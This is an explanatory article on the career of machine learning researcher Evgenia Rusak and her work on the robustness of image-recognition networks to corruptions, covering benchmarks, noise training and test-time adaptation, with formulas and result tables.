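# Evgenia Rusak: career and research on the robustness of neural networks

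## Who is Evgenia Rusak, and what has the career been so far?

Evgenia Rusak is a machine learning researcher who trained as a physicist in Karlsruhe and then did doctoral research in Tübingen, in southern Germany. The research is about why image-recognition systems fail on pictures that differ from the ones they were trained on. Between 2019 and 2025 Rusak co-wrote eleven papers on this problem and related questions, from the effect of snow and blur on object recognition to the contents of very large image collections taken from the web.

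Neural networks are programs with many adjustable numbers, which a training procedure tunes on examples until the outputs fit the correct answers. According to *Towards Robust Machine Learning* (2025), a doctoral thesis from the University of Tübingen, such networks often excel on inputs that closely match their training data but frequently fail on inputs that differ even slightly. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift. Suppose a phone app that names dog breeds was trained on sharp daylight photographs. If an owner uses it in falling snow, it may get the breed wrong, even though a passer-by could name the breed as easily as ever.

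Robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when its inputs change in ways that should not matter. Image corruptions are ordinary degradations, such as snow, sensor noise, blur and heavy compression, that nobody intends as an attack. The explainer *Corruption Robustness* distinguishes robustness to corruptions from adversarial robustness, which concerns worst-case changes to an input.

### From physics to machine learning

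Rusak studied physics at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, earning a bachelor's degree (2009–2012) and a master's (2012–2015). According to Rusak's CV, the bachelor's project was to calculate the forces that light exerts on small particles, and the master's thesis was on the coupling of quantum emitters to nanoantennas. A quantum emitter, such as a single molecule, gives off light one photon at a time. A nanoantenna is a structure about the size of a wavelength of light or smaller that concentrates light in a small spot or sends it in a preferred direction, roughly as an aerial does with radio waves.

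Rusak's CV lists four physics papers. Rusak was first author of the earliest, on antennas that strengthen and direct the light from an emitter (*Applied Physics Letters*, 2014). Two others, in *ACS Nano* (2015) and *ACS Photonics* (2016), are about metasurfaces, thin layers patterned with tiny structures that together shape a beam of light.

The last of the four, again with Rusak as first author, came out in 2019 in *Nature Communications*, which the CV lists as the journal where the master's work appeared. It is about "higher order multipole transitions" in molecules near a metal nanoantenna. A molecule is normally so much smaller than the wavelength of light that the field is nearly uniform across it. A uniform electric field can drive only the simplest transition, the electric dipole, in which charge shifts from one end of the molecule to the other. Higher-order transitions are usually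 far weaker. The electric quadrupole, for instance, responds only to a field that varies across the molecule. Close to a nanoantenna, the field changes over a few nanometres, so transitions that are otherwise too faint to notice can become strong and can reinforce or cancel one another.

Machine learning first appears in Rusak's CV in 2017, with a post as research assistant at the FZI, a research centre for information technology. Rusak worked there on using a learned model to estimate how far an electric car can still drive. The University of Tübingen's staff page *Evgenia Rusak* also lists a 2018 paper on a neural network for automated fault detection. Rusak was the first author, and the last was Oliver Bringmann, who became one of Rusak's two doctoral supervisors. Julian Bitterwolf, another co-author, later worked with Rusak on a paper about image corruptions. Rusak therefore moved from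 optics to robustness by way of applied engineering, including work on cars before the doctorate.

### The doctorate in Tübingen

In June 2018 Rusak joined the International Max Planck Research School for Intelligent Systems (IMPRS-IS), a doctoral programme. According to the CV, Rusak's doctoral work began in December 2018, supervised by Bringmann at the University of Tübingen and Wieland Brendel at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. The CV lists the research areas as generalisation beyond the training data, robustness to distribution shifts, continual learning (in which a model keeps learning from new data) and learning from datasets that combine several kinds of input, such as pictures and text.

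Rusak's university post was at Bringmann's chair for embedded systems, the computers built into other machines, in the computer science department. Rusak also taught there, on subjects that had little to do with robustness. The University of Tübingen lists Rusak under a course on advanced topics in embedded systems in 2019, courses on their architecture in the winters of 2019, 2020 and 2021, and one on efficient machine learning in hardware in the summers of 2021 and 2022.

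Rusak's research on vision is closer to the work of Brendel, who also took a first degree in physics, then completed a doctorate in computational neuroscience in Paris and came to Tübingen as a postdoctoral researcher in Matthias Bethge's group. According to the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an AI research institute, Brendel became a team lead at the Tübingen AI Center in 2018, the year Rusak's doctorate began, and won funding for a group on robust machine learning in 2020. Brendel moved to the Max Planck Institute in May 2022 and has been a fellow of the ELLIS Institute since September 2023. These moves probably explain why Rusak's name appears under several institutions although the supervisor stayed the same.

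The Brendel Lab says it aims to build vision systems that see and understand the world as humans do. It attributes the failures of present networks to "shortcut learning", in which a network learns whatever statistical pattern is enough to solve the training task, whether or not the pattern has anything to do with what makes the answer right. If nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass, green pixels are a fairly good sign of a cow, and a network that relies on them will do well until it is shown a cow on a beach. On this view, a distribution shift exposes a fault the network already had. The explanation is broad, and experiments are needed to tell whether it accounts for a particular failure.

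The CV does not list Bethge as a supervisor, but Bethge co-authored most of the papers. The counts below come from the eleven papers Rusak lists in *Publications (Machine Learning)*.

| Co-author | Papers, of 11 | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Wieland Brendel | 11 | 2019–2025 |
| Matthias Bethge | 8 | 2019–2025 |
| Oliver Bringmann | 6 | 2019–2022, 2025 |
| Steffen Schneider | 3 | 2020–2022 |
| Roland Zimmermann | 3 | 2020–2025 |
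| Prasanna Mayilvahanan | 2 | 2024–2025 |

Bringmann, Brendel and Bethge co-authored all five papers from 2019 to 2022. Of the six from 2023 onwards, Brendel co-authored all six, Bethge three and Bringmann one. This later work comes mainly from Brendel's circle and turns from weather and noise towards training data. Author lists give some indication of Rusak's share of the work, though not of who had which idea. Rusak is sole first author of two papers and has an asterisk, the usual sign of equal contribution among lead authors, on five more. Others led the remaining four, all from 2023 or later.

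Rusak's own list of eleven papers leaves out the 2018 paper on fault detection. The Brendel Lab's page *Evgenia Rusak* has thirteen entries, including earlier versions of two papers and one paper missing from Rusak's list, on a defect of contrastive learning (a training method that teaches a network which examples belong together).

### The internship at Meta

From December 2022 to April 2023, Rusak was a research intern at FAIR, Meta's fundamental AI research lab, supervised by Ari Morcos and Kamalika Chaudhuri. The internship was on data curation, which means deciding which examples to keep in the huge collections of captioned pictures used to train current vision models. Rusak and Amro Abbas led a paper on pruning such collections, co-authored by Morcos and Chaudhuri, that appeared in 2024 at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

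The internship lasted five months at most, but it marks a change of subject. Rusak's papers up to 2022 were mostly about how a network trained on a given dataset could cope with unfamiliar images. Three of the papers from 2024 and 2025 examine the training set itself. The internship may not have caused this change, since web-scale datasets were becoming the normal way to train vision models in those years. Test images that are a distribution shift for a model trained on a small, tidy dataset may be familiar to a model trained on a large part of the web.

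### Workshops and reviewing

Rusak helped to organise two workshops, which are meetings of about a day attached to a large conference. Shift Happens, held at the machine learning conference ICML in 2022, collected new test sets and measures for computer vision models. Its organisers wanted to bring some order to the many existing robustness benchmarks and to measure desirable or troublesome properties of models that accuracy alone may not reveal. Rusak was also first author of ImageNet-D, a test set that appeared at the workshop.

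The other, the Test-Time Adaptation workshop at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2024, was about systems that keep updating while in use, whereas engineers usually train a model, freeze it and then deploy it. Rusak had co-written two papers on test-time adaptation before the workshop.

The CV also lists regular peer reviewing for seven conferences and journals, and four awards for that reviewing. NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, placed Rusak in the top 10% of its reviewers in 2020. ICLR named Rusak a highlighted reviewer in 2022, and CVPR and the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* gave similar awards in 2023.

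### Stated aims

Rusak has described the purpose of the work more than once, with changing emphasis. The English version of the University of Tübingen's *Evgenia Rusak*, apparently the oldest of these statements, starts with autonomous cars. Rusak writes there that if they are to replace human drivers, they must always make the right decisions, and that bad weather is a big problem for tasks such as object detection (finding and labelling the things in a scene). The doctoral work aimed to make networks more robust to "natural distortions such as rain or snow". This aim is practical, and progress is easy to test, since anyone can add artificial snow to a photograph and count a network's errors.

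The German version doesn't mention cars. In it, Rusak writes more generally about vision models under distribution shift and what a model gains when it is allowed to adapt to the shifts it encounters. Rusak's CV describes an interest in generalisation "from a data-centric viewpoint", which means looking for the causes of success and failure in the training data before looking at the network's design. More specifically, Rusak wants to test popular foundation models (large, general-purpose models that others build on) with inputs unlike their training data, and to find out how learning from several kinds of input at once, such as pictures and text, changes what a network learns.

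None of these statements mentions catastrophic risk, AI governance, or AI alignment in the sense of making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. The safety concern that Rusak has put in writing is the one about cars in bad weather. The word "alignment" appears in one title on the publication list, the 2024 workshop paper *Removing High Frequency Information Improves DNN Behavioral Alignment*, where it refers to how closely a network's behaviour on images resembles that of people. The Brendel Lab names safety and "human-aligned agents" among its aims, but this describes the whole group's programme and should not be read as Rusak's opinion.

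### Present position

Rusak's CV still describes its subject as a doctoral student at the University of Tübingen and the Max Planck Institute. The CV is undated, but its latest entries are from 2024 and it omits the two papers from 2025. The German staff page describes the research with the words "During my PhD, I have been working", which suggests that the doctorate is finished or nearly so. Two undated membership lists of Brendel's group, from different versions of ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Robust Machine Learning*, also suggest this. One includes Rusak among the doctoral students. The other does not, and it is probably newer, because it lists Thomas Klein as a group lead, while the first lists Klein as a doctoral student.

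Rusak has therefore probably left the group, but this does not prove that Rusak has the degree. The university, the institute and Rusak's own CV give no completion date or later employer. The last post they confirm with an approximate date is doctoral student in Tübingen, in 2024. Two more papers, both with Brendel, followed in 2025.

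## How did Rusak measure and reduce the harm that noise and bad weather do to image recognition?

Two of Rusak's earliest papers on robustness build on ImageNet-C, a test set that Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019). They made it by adding artificial corruptions to photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 categories. Rusak and co-authors extended the test to object detection, then looked for a way to train networks to do better on ImageNet-C.

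### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

ImageNet-C contains 15 kinds of corruption. Three are noise, four are blur, four imitate weather or daylight (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and four are grouped as digital, including pixelation and JPEG compression. Each comes in five strengths, so every photograph appears in 75 damaged versions. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on these corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how well a network handles kinds of damage that were absent from its training data.

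Fog hides a dog more thoroughly than a change of brightness does, so raw error rates for different corruptions are hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network that serves as the yardstick. For a corruption $c$, the corruption error is

$$CE_c = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E^{\text{AlexNet}}_{s,c}}$$

where $E_{s,c}$ is the share of images the network gets wrong at strength $s$. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 ratios, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better.

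ResNet-50, a standard image classifier of the period, misclassifies 70.7% of images with Gaussian noise, which adds an independent random amount to every pixel value. AlexNet misclassifies 88.6%. Both rates are averaged over the five strengths of noise. Dividing ResNet-50's error rate by AlexNet's gives a corruption error of about 80%. For brightness, the error rates are 32.0% for ResNet-50 and 56.5% for AlexNet, which gives a corruption error of 57%. Averaged over all 15 corruptions, ResNet-50 has an mCE of 76.7%.

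ResNet-50 scores better than AlexNet on that figure mostly because it is better at recognizing ordinary photographs. It misclassifies 23.9% of them, while AlexNet misclassifies 43.5%. Gaussian noise raises the error rate slightly more for ResNet-50, the newer network, than for AlexNet (46.8 points compared with 45.1). Hendrycks and Dietterich also computed a relative score, which subtracts the errors on clean images first, and by that measure they found almost no progress between the two generations of networks.

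### Object detection when winter is coming

A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, but object detection, which a self-driving car needs, also requires a box around each object. *Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) introduced the equivalent of ImageNet-C for this task. Rusak was one of four equal lead authors. She helped to conceive the benchmark and, with Benjamin Mitzkus, wrote the software that corrupts the images.

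They adapted the 15 corruptions to pictures of any size and applied them, at all five strengths, to the test images of three well-known datasets: Pascal VOC and COCO, which are general collections, and Cityscapes, which consists of street scenes. The corrupted versions are called Pascal-C, Coco-C and Cityscapes-C. Four further corruptions, such as speckle noise, are available for tuning a model, so the original 15 can be reserved for the final test.

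The basic score is average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and rewards a detector for finding the objects without false alarms. On Pascal a box counts as correct if it overlaps the true box by at least half, measured as the area the two share divided by the area they cover together. COCO and Cityscapes use an average over thresholds from 50% to 95%. If $P_{c,s}$ is this score under corruption $c$ at strength $s$, then mean performance under corruption (mPC) and relative performance under corruption (rPC) are

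$$mPC = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{c=1}^{15}\frac{1}{5}\sum_{s=1}^{5}P_{c,s}, \qquad rPC = \frac{mPC}{P_{\text{clean}}}$$

These formulas measure each detector against its own score on clean pictures rather than against AlexNet. The results below are for Faster R-CNN, a widely used detector.

| Dataset | Training images | Clean score | mPC | rPC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal | standard | 80.5 | 48.6 | 60.4% |
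| Pascal | stylised | 68.0 | 50.0 | 73.5% |
| Pascal | both | 80.4 | 56.2 | 69.9% |
| COCO | standard | 36.3 | 18.2 | 50.2% |
| COCO | stylised | 21.5 | 14.1 | 65.6% |
| COCO | both | 34.6 | 20.4 | 58.9% |
| Cityscapes | standard | 36.4 | 12.2 | 33.4% |
| Cityscapes | stylised | 28.5 | 14.7 | 51.5% |
| Cityscapes | both | 36.3 | 17.2 | 47.4% |

With standard training, the detector lost about 40% of its score on Pascal, half on COCO and two thirds on Cityscapes, where many objects are small. A stronger backbone, the part of the network that encodes the image, raised the share of its score that the detector kept on COCO from 50.2% to 56.6%. More elaborate methods for drawing the boxes left it at about 50%. Apparently, later stages can't repair a first encoding that is already damaged.

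The remedy was to repaint the training pictures. A style-transfer program replaced the texture of each photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting but kept the shapes, so a detector that relied on texture would do badly in training. Training on repainted images alone lowered scores on clean pictures too much. Training on both repainted and ordinary images kept nearly all of the clean score on Pascal and Cityscapes, and 34.6 of 36.3 points on COCO. It also recovered between an eighth and a quarter of the points lost to corruption.

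Adding repainted images to the training data also seemed to help in real bad weather, but the evidence is not strong. Michaelis and colleagues trained a detector on clear-weather pictures from BDD100k, a set of driving videos. It scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. The rain test was mild, since many pictures labeled "rainy" show little more than a wet road. Adding repainted images raised the snow score only to 24.2. In a separate test, they raised the score of a detector trained on daytime pictures from 21.5 to 22.5 on night scenes. The gain was larger on Foggy Cityscapes, where the score in the densest fog rose from 18.7 to 26.2, but that fog was computer-generated.

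It was harder to explain at the time why impulse noise does far more harm than fog. Fog changes nearly every pixel by a large amount but does moderate harm, while impulse noise drastically changes only a few pixels. The size of the change is evidently a poor guide to the harm, and something about fine, local detail seems to matter more.

### Training on noise

Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, tried the old idea of adding random noise to training images. Earlier researchers had reported little or no benefit for corruptions other than the noise itself. Rusak and colleagues changed the method by starting from a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, adding Gaussian noise to only half the images in each batch, and carefully tuning the strength of the noise.

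Training worked best with strong noise, with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of about 0.5 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This is enough to make a picture look like a badly tuned television. Accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 49.4%, while accuracy on clean images hardly changed (76.1% to 75.9%). The network also improved on some kinds of damage that were absent from its training. Accuracy rose from 27% to 38% under glass blur, the effect of a frosted window, and from 53% to 62% under JPEG compression, but fell slightly in fog, from 46% to 44%.

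In the second part of the paper, Rusak and colleagues replace the Gaussian noise with noise that a small network generates, a method they call adversarial noise training.

1. A generator with four small layers takes in Gaussian random numbers and turns them into noise. It handles each pixel separately, so it can change how often large and small values occur but cannot draw patterns.
2. The program scales the noise to a fixed overall size, about that of Gaussian noise with $\sigma = 0.5$. Without such a limit the generator could succeed by simply blotting out the picture.
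3. An update to the generator makes the classifier's errors on noisy pictures worse.
4. An update to the classifier then reduces those errors. Half of its batch is clean, 30% carries noise from the current generator and 20% carries noise from earlier generators, so that the classifier doesn't forget what it has already learned to withstand.
5. The two kinds of update alternate. About three times in each pass through the training data, a new generator, trained from scratch against the current classifier, replaces the old one, which may have got stuck on a single kind of noise.

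In symbols, with $f_\theta$ for the classifier, $p_\phi$ for the generator's noise distribution and $L$ for the classifier's loss on a picture $x$ with label $y$, the two networks play

$$\min_\theta \max_\phi \; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim p_\phi}\left[L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\right], \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2=\epsilon$$

Ordinary adversarial training computes a separate worst-case change for each picture, whereas the generator here has to find one distribution of noise that makes all of them harder to recognize. Ordinary adversarial training hurt performance. One ResNet-50 trained that way reached only 29.1% accuracy on ImageNet-C, and its accuracy in fog dropped to 5.8%.

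The learned noise caused errors at a smaller size than Gaussian noise did. The standard network misclassified a typical image once Gaussian noise reached size 39.0, but noise from the generator had to reach only 16.2. After adversarial noise training, a newly trained generator needed noise of size 95.4 to cause an error, compared with 31.8 for the network trained on plain Gaussian noise.

In one variant, the generator produces noise that is correlated across patches of three by three pixels and looks a little like snow. A network trained on this noise had 39% accuracy on images corrupted with snow, against 36% for the pixel-by-pixel version. Rusak and colleagues also combined this variant with stylised training images. All the networks in the table are versions of ResNet-50. AugMix is a rival method by Hendrycks and colleagues that blends several random edits of an image.

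| Training | Clean accuracy | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise | mCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 39.2% | 42.3% | 77 |
| Stylised and standard images | 74.6% | 45.2% | 46.6% | 69 |
| AugMix | 77.5% | 48.3% | 50.4% | 65 |
| Gaussian noise, $\sigma = 0.5$ | 75.9% | 49.4% | 47.1% | 64 |
| Adversarial noise, single pixels | 76.0% | 51.1% | 47.7% | 62 |
| Adversarial noise, 3×3 patches | 76.1% | 50.4% | 47.0% | 63 |
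| Adversarial noise, 3×3 patches, and stylised images | 74.1% | 52.6% | 50.6% | 61 |

Three of the 15 corruptions in ImageNet-C are noise, and one is exactly the Gaussian noise used in training, which comes close to training on the test. Rusak and colleagues raised this problem themselves and recomputed every score without the three noise corruptions (the fourth column).

On the remaining 12 corruptions, Gaussian training gains 4.8 points over the standard network, about half the 10.2 points it gains on the full set. The ranking also changes, with AugMix now beating every version that uses noise alone. The best combination leads AugMix by only 0.2 points and gives up 3.4 points on clean images. Adversarial noise, the elaborate part of the method, also looks less important, since it adds at most 0.6 points to the result from plain Gaussian noise. The simple finding in the title is more durable.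 Training with strong random noise takes almost no extra computation and also helps against blur and compression.

### Coarse shapes and fine detail

Two later lines of work, both co-authored by Rusak, suggest an explanation for this based on spatial frequency. Any picture is a sum of waves of different frequencies. The low frequencies carry broad shapes and gradual shading, and the high frequencies carry fine texture and sharp edges.

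In *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023) measured how much a network relies on low frequencies, which carry an image's coarse structure, rather than high ones. They combined the low frequencies of one picture with the high frequencies of another, such as a frog and a truck, and moved the dividing line until the network was equally likely to name either. A lower dividing line means the network relies more on low frequencies. The line was at 0.371 of the highest frequency the image can hold for a network trained to imitate activity in the visual cortex of mice, which had proved unusually robust, compared with 0.528 for an ordinary network.

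They then ran the test on robust networks that other groups had trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny pictures in ten categories. All of them relied more on low frequencies than ordinary networks did, but this is only a correlation, since the networks differed in many other ways. Li and colleagues also trained a network with a fixed blurring layer in front of it, and it became more robust to corruptions and adversarial attacks. This is causal evidence that removing fine detail can produce robustness, though other networks may be robust for other reasons.

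This explanation has limits. Too much blur made the networks worse again, and the relation was weaker on ImageNet's larger images. Adversarially trained networks also did worse than a standard network on corrupted images, despite their preference for low frequencies.

It fits the noise experiments rather well. Gaussian noise is equally strong at all frequencies, whereas photographs have most of their power in the low ones, so heavy noise obscures fine detail first and leaves a network with little but coarse structure. Li and colleagues sorted the 15 corruptions by frequency. In the 2020 results, Gaussian training gives average gains of about 31 points for their high-frequency group (the three kinds of noise), 8 for the middle group (blur, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG) and 1 for the low-frequency group (snow, frost, fog, brightness and contrast). A network that had stopped relying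 on fine detail would show this pattern. The small gains on weather corruptions are a problem for cars that use image recognition in winter.

In the other line of work, Rusak and her colleagues tested whether removing fine detail from images makes a network behave more like a person. In a 2024 workshop paper, Wolff, Rusak and Brendel blurred pictures before showing them to a trained network, without retraining it. Wolff, Klein and colleagues expanded this into a full conference paper, *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026). It lists Cohere, an AI company, as one of Rusak's affiliations, which suggests a move into industry.

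Their main measure is error consistency, written $\kappa$, the degree to which two observers get the same images wrong beyond what chance would produce. If a person and a network are each right on 80% of images, chance would lead them to agree, by both being right or both being wrong, on 68%. If they agree on 84%, which is halfway from 68% to 100%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. A second measure, shape bias, uses pictures that combine the shape of one thing with the texture of another. It is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all answers that match either the shape or the texture.

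The network was a large version of CLIP, a model trained on captioned web pictures to match images with text. People had seen each of the same images for a fifth of a second.

| | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| CLIP, blurred images | 0.37 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| People | 0.43 | 0.96 | 0.72 |

Only the blur changed, so blurring caused the change in these scores. The result also weakens other researchers' theory that Imagen, an image generator, became more human-like by learning to generate pictures. Imagen had held the record for error consistency at 0.31, but it shrinks its input to 64 by 64 pixels, and the same shrinking raised CLIP's score to 0.35.

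Why the blur works is less certain. Wolff and colleagues argue that it imitates the eye, which passes on little fine detail in such a short glimpse. To support this, they filtered the images according to measured human sensitivity and got a consistency of 0.365, about as good as the best blur. But part of the rise may be arithmetic, because consistency can be high only if the model and people make a similar number of errors, and the blur brought CLIP's accuracy down to the human level.

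That loss of accuracy matters for robustness because most of the test images were distorted. Li and colleagues trained their networks with the blur, which made them more robust. Adding blur to CLIP only after training made it more human-like but slightly less accurate.

### Corruption robustness in 2025 and 2026

The ImageNet-C scores above are now dated. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, found that results on ImageNet-C were levelling off. They also found that noise, blur and compression are already common in LAION, a family of public datasets of captioned web pictures, so these corruptions are not new to models trained on such data. Their replacement test uses six deliberately bizarre distortions, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other pictures. These were hard for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the best vision models matched or beat the best of 19 human participants.

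Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 open models that answer questions about pictures and found that they often handled heavy noise and compression well but still had odd weak spots. On a set of general picture questions, a severe loss of brightness lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest glass blur lowered it by 8.1 and crude resampling of the image lowered it by up to 34.

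Newer commercial models can predict fairly well how much worse they will perform on poor images. *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) compared models' predictions of their own losses on four kinds of degraded image with a simple guess based on other models' average loss. The predictions of GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were only 2 and 3 points further from the truth than that guess. Open models were 15 points further off.

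## Can a trained model adjust itself to new conditions?

Noise training and repainted pictures make a network more robust before it is used. From 2020, Rusak and Steffen Schneider, a fellow doctoral student in the IMPRS-IS programme, worked on test-time adaptation, in which the network adjusts to the images it receives in use. These images have no labels, but a car in a snowstorm takes thousands of pictures through the same snow, and together they reveal a good deal about what has changed.

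### Correcting the stored statistics

Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, started from batch normalisation, a component of nearly all leading image classifiers of the time. Each layer of such a network has many channels, and each channel responds to one kind of pattern, such as an edge or a patch of fur. Batch normalisation keeps these responses in a standard range. It turns a response $z$ in channel $c$ into

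$$\hat z = \gamma_c\,\frac{z-\mu_c}{\sigma_c}+\beta_c$$

where $\mu_c$ and $\sigma_c$ are the mean and standard deviation of the channel's responses, and $\gamma_c$ and $\beta_c$ are a scale and a shift that the network learns. During training, the program computes the mean and standard deviation afresh for each batch of images. Afterwards it uses stored values, averaged over the training set, for every new image.

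The stored values are right only as long as new images resemble the training images. For example, sensor noise adds tiny edges everywhere, even in a clear sky, so a channel that responds to sharp edges has a higher average response. Subtracting the old mean then no longer centres the responses on zero, and all later layers receive numbers outside the range they were trained to handle. This is a case of covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the correct labels don't, as when a dog is photographed in snow.

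The remedy is to measure the mean and variance again on the test images. A handful of images gives an unreliable estimate, so Schneider and Rusak mixed it with the stored values:

$$\bar\mu=w\,\mu_s+(1-w)\,\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=w\,\sigma_s^2+(1-w)\,\sigma_t^2,\qquad w=\frac{N}{N+n}$$

Here $s$ stands for the stored values, $t$ for the test values and $n$ for the number of test images. The test values have weight $1-w = n/(N+n)$, where $N$ sets how many test images the stored values count as. With $N=16$ and $n=48$, the stored values have weight 0.25 and the test values 0.75, so a stored mean of 0 and a test mean of 2 become 1.5. Nothing else in the network changes, and the method needs no labels or further training.

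It lowered ResNet-50's mCE on ImageNet-C from 76.7% to 62.2%. A single test image was enough to reach 71.4%, eight images lowered it to 65.0%, and going beyond 32 to 64 images helped little. Without the stored values ($N=0$), the network needed about eight images just to match its unadapted score. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2021) also found that about 32 images were enough for a large improvement.

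Rescaling can't restore features that corruption has wiped out, so its success means that many of the features a network relies on must still be there. The correction raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 50.7%. The network scores 76.1% on clean images, so this recovered about a third of the loss. These figures don't quite support Schneider and colleagues' suggestion that shifts in mean and variance explain most of the lost performance.

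The method also depends on the test images sharing a problem. When Schneider and colleagues shuffled the corruptions so that each batch contained a mixture, the error rate fell only from 61.1% to 60.9%. On ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 gets them wrong, the error rate stayed above 99%. The correction made almost no difference to ResNeXt-101, a larger network pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram pictures (51.7% to 51.6% mCE), and it made a still larger version slightly worse. Training on so many varied pictures may already remove the shift that the method corrects.

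### Should benchmarks report adapted scores?

The standard ImageNet-C evaluation treats every image as if the network had never seen that type of corruption. Schneider and colleagues argue that this underestimates robustness in many real settings. A hospital scanner or a camera above a production line, for example, distorts its images in the same way day after day. They therefore propose reporting two more scores, one after the network adapts to eight images and one after it adapts to all images with the same corruption and severity.

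The choice of score can change which training method looks best. All the networks below are versions of ResNet-50, and the figures are mCE. DeepAugment creates new training images by passing photographs through randomly altered networks.

| Training | Unadapted | Eight images | Full adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.7 | 65.0 | 62.2 |
| AugMix | 65.3 | 55.4 | 51.0 |
| Adversarial noise | 63.4 | 56.1 | 53.6 |
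| Adversarial noise and stylised images | 60.7 | 55.3 | 53.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 53.6 | 48.4 | 45.4 |

With adaptation, AugMix overtakes Rusak's adversarial noise training. Adding stylised images gives a 2.7-point improvement before adaptation, but none after full adaptation. Adapting at test time apparently provides some of the benefit of those training methods with almost no extra effort. The case for adapted scores is weaker for a system such as a phone app, which receives unrelated pictures from thousands of users. The ordinary score is still the relevant one there, and the proposal keeps it.

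### Training on the model's own predictions

Correcting the statistics does not change what the network has learned. In *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021), Rusak, Schneider and colleagues then trained the network itself on unlabelled test images. The paper appeared in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2022. The project began while Schneider was an intern at Amazon in Tübingen.

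Self-learning means training a model on its own predictions. One form is pseudo-labelling:

1. A copy of the network, the teacher, predicts a class for each test image. Its top choice becomes the pseudo-label.
2. An update to a second copy, the student, makes that label more probable.
3. The student's new settings replace the teacher's, and the cycle repeats.

Entropy minimisation doesn't use explicit labels. Entropy, $-\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, measures how uncertain a prediction is. For two classes with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4 it is 0.67, and for 0.9 and 0.1 it is 0.33. Each update lowers the entropy, which makes the network more confident in the class it already rates most probable.

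It may seem odd that a network can improve without being told anything new. The hope is that most of its guesses are right, and that reinforcing them also corrects its answers on similar images where it guessed wrong. The danger is that it reinforces its mistakes as well. Ordinary cross-entropy loss, $-\log p$, makes this worse, because it penalises the student most heavily where it gives the pseudo-label a low probability $p$, and those are often the labels that are wrong. Rusak and Schneider replaced it with a loss that other researchers had designed for unreliable labels:

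$$\ell=\frac{1-p^q}{q}$$

With $q=0.8$, the value they used, a label with $p=0.9$ has a loss of 0.101, close to the 0.105 of cross-entropy. At $p=0.2$ the loss is 0.905 instead of 1.609. The effect on training is larger than the difference in loss, because the gradient, which drives each update, is $p^q$ times that of cross-entropy. This leaves 92% of the gradient for the label with $p=0.9$ and 28% for the one with $p=0.2$.

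*Adapting imagenet-scale models to complex distribution shifts with self-learning*, the first version of the paper, names three crucial choices: using this loss, updating the teacher quickly, and training very few of the network's parameters. In convolutional networks such as ResNet-50, training changes only the scales $\gamma$ and shifts $\beta$ of batch normalisation, which are well under 1% of the parameters, while the program re-estimates the means and variances. On four corruptions set aside for tuning, this gave an mCE of 48.9%, compared with 51.5% for updating all parameters and 60.2% for updating only the last layer. A vision transformer, a newer kind of network without batch normalisation, did best when all its weights could change.

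The next table includes results on ImageNet-R, a set of 30,000 artistic renditions such as cartoons and embroidery. EfficientNet-L2 is a very large network that was also trained on 300 million extra images. The ImageNet-C figures are mCE, and the others are plain error rates.

| Test | Network | Unadapted | Robust pseudo-labels | Entropy minimisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | ResNet-50 | 76.7 | 50.5 | 51.6 |
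| ImageNet-C | ResNeXt-101, Instagram | 51.7 | 40.9 | 40.8 |
| ImageNet-C | EfficientNet-L2 | 28.3 | 22.0 | 23.0 |
| ImageNet-R | ResNet-50 | 63.8 | 54.1 | 56.1 |
| ImageNet-R | EfficientNet-L2 | 23.5 | 17.4 | 19.7 |
| ImageNet-A | EfficientNet-L2 | 16.5 | 14.8 | 15.5 |

EfficientNet-L2 with robust pseudo-labels achieved the best results reported until then on these three tests. Self-learning also helped the Instagram-trained network, which corrected statistics had not improved. Most of the gain comes from self-learning, whether with robust pseudo-labels or entropy minimisation. The robust loss adds only about a point on ImageNet-C, and entropy minimisation did better on small datasets such as CIFAR-10.

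Self-learning needs some correct guesses to begin with. ResNet-50 gets no image in ImageNet-A right, so all its pseudo-labels there are wrong, and adaptation raised its accuracy to only 0.13%, about what random guessing would give. Like the simpler method, self-learning needs a consistent shift. On tissue images from a hospital absent from the training data, it raised tumour-detection accuracy from 63.1% to 91.0%, although correcting the statistics alone achieved 88.0%. On satellite images that mixed several regions of the world, it lowered accuracy slightly.

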